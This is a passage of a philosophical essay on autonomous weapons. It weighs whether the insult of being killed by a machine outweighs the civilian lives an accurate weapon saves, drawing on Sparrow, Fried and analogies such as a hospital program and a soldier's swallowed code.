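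The answer fits the hospital fairly well. If the doctors decide, twelve patients die of their illnesses, and the hospital has failed to save them. Unlike a stranger who fails to save somebody, the hospital owes its patients good care, so it also wrongs them if it keeps a worse method for no good reason. But if the program really insulted people who hadn't agreed to it, that would be a reason to keep the doctors. A hospital can usually ask its patients, though. Once they have agreed to the program, using it doesn't wrong them, so the distinction no longer applies. If they prefer the doctors, the hospital can keep using them because its patients want it to.

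The distinction fits badly in war, where nobody can ask. The commander is choosing between insulting 200 people and killing ten more, and since his own army's missiles kill those ten civilians, it would be peculiar to call their deaths a failure to save. He can say that he doesn't intend the deaths and that his pilots take every care. But the laws of war already require attackers to choose their means with the aim of keeping civilian deaths as low as they can, so the villagers have a complaint against him as well, that he killed their relatives when he could have avoided it.

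Sparrow argues that causing fewer deaths than human soldiers do is the wrong standard for a weapon. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse himself by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. We can demand that soldiers get it right every time, even though they seldom do, and Sparrow thinks only someone who cared only about the number of casualties would send a machine he expected to get it wrong.

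That is convincing about the soldier, but the commander's position is different. He has to send somebody or something, and he knows roughly how many civilians will die in each case. He isn't excusing his own carelessness by comparing it with other people's. If it is wrong to send a machine that will probably kill two civilians by mistake, sending pilots who will probably kill three can't be much better merely because the pilots could in principle have killed none.

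The critic could also argue against attacking at all. If the army can't take the hilltop with pilots without killing too many civilians, and can't use the weapon without wronging the fighters, perhaps it should leave the hilltop alone. The gunner would then go on shelling the town, and the army would have failed to save the people who die. The distinction does apply here, and Fried's principle covers the case exactly, because the army would be refusing to do wrong even to prevent a greater wrong by others.

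How much this helps depends on how serious the wrong is. The surgeon is plainly right to refuse because the wrong would be killing someone. But we think some lesser wrongs are permissible when lives are at stake. We may shame a man in front of his friends if he won't hand over a lifebelt otherwise, and I may break a promise to be home by six to drive a stranger to hospital. An insult alone seems more like these wrongs than like killing a healthy patient. The critic will say that the fighter suffers more than an insult, since the army also takes his life. But the cases of the pilot and the robot both assume that the army may take his life, so the insult is the only wrong left to weigh.

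Some expressive wrongs seem too bad to commit even to save lives. Suppose an army could save ten civilians by hanging the mutilated bodies of dead soldiers along the road, because the sight would frighten the enemy into surrendering a week early. I suspect most people would say it shouldn't. Now suppose a dead soldier has swallowed a capsule containing the code that will disarm a bomb in a market. Hardly anyone would object to cutting his body open to get it, although the cut might be as deep as any made in the bodies along the road.

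Both cases could save ten lives, but in the first, the degradation is what saves them. The enemy surrenders because the army has treated their dead with contempt, so the army has to want the contempt to be there and to be seen. In the second, the army wants the code. If the soldier's family believe that opening a body is always a desecration, the army can regret that, apologise to them and bury him properly, and the plan will work just as well.

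An accurate weapon is like the search for the code. It spares the ten civilians because it is better at finding the gunner, and it would spare them just as well in a society where no one found it insulting. If armies instead used a weapon because the enemy found it degrading to die that way, it would be like the bodies on the road, and critics would be right to reject it even if it shortened the war.

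A critic can still say that the army wrongs the gunner as a means of saving the civilians, not as a by-product. On this view, he has a right that a person decide whether he dies, and the army saves the civilians by taking that decision away from people. If he has that right, the army violates it on purpose, whatever anyone takes the weapon to mean. But then the objection depends on the right rather than on what the killing expresses, and the critic needs to explain why the right is so strong that ten people who had no part in the shelling should die to protect it.
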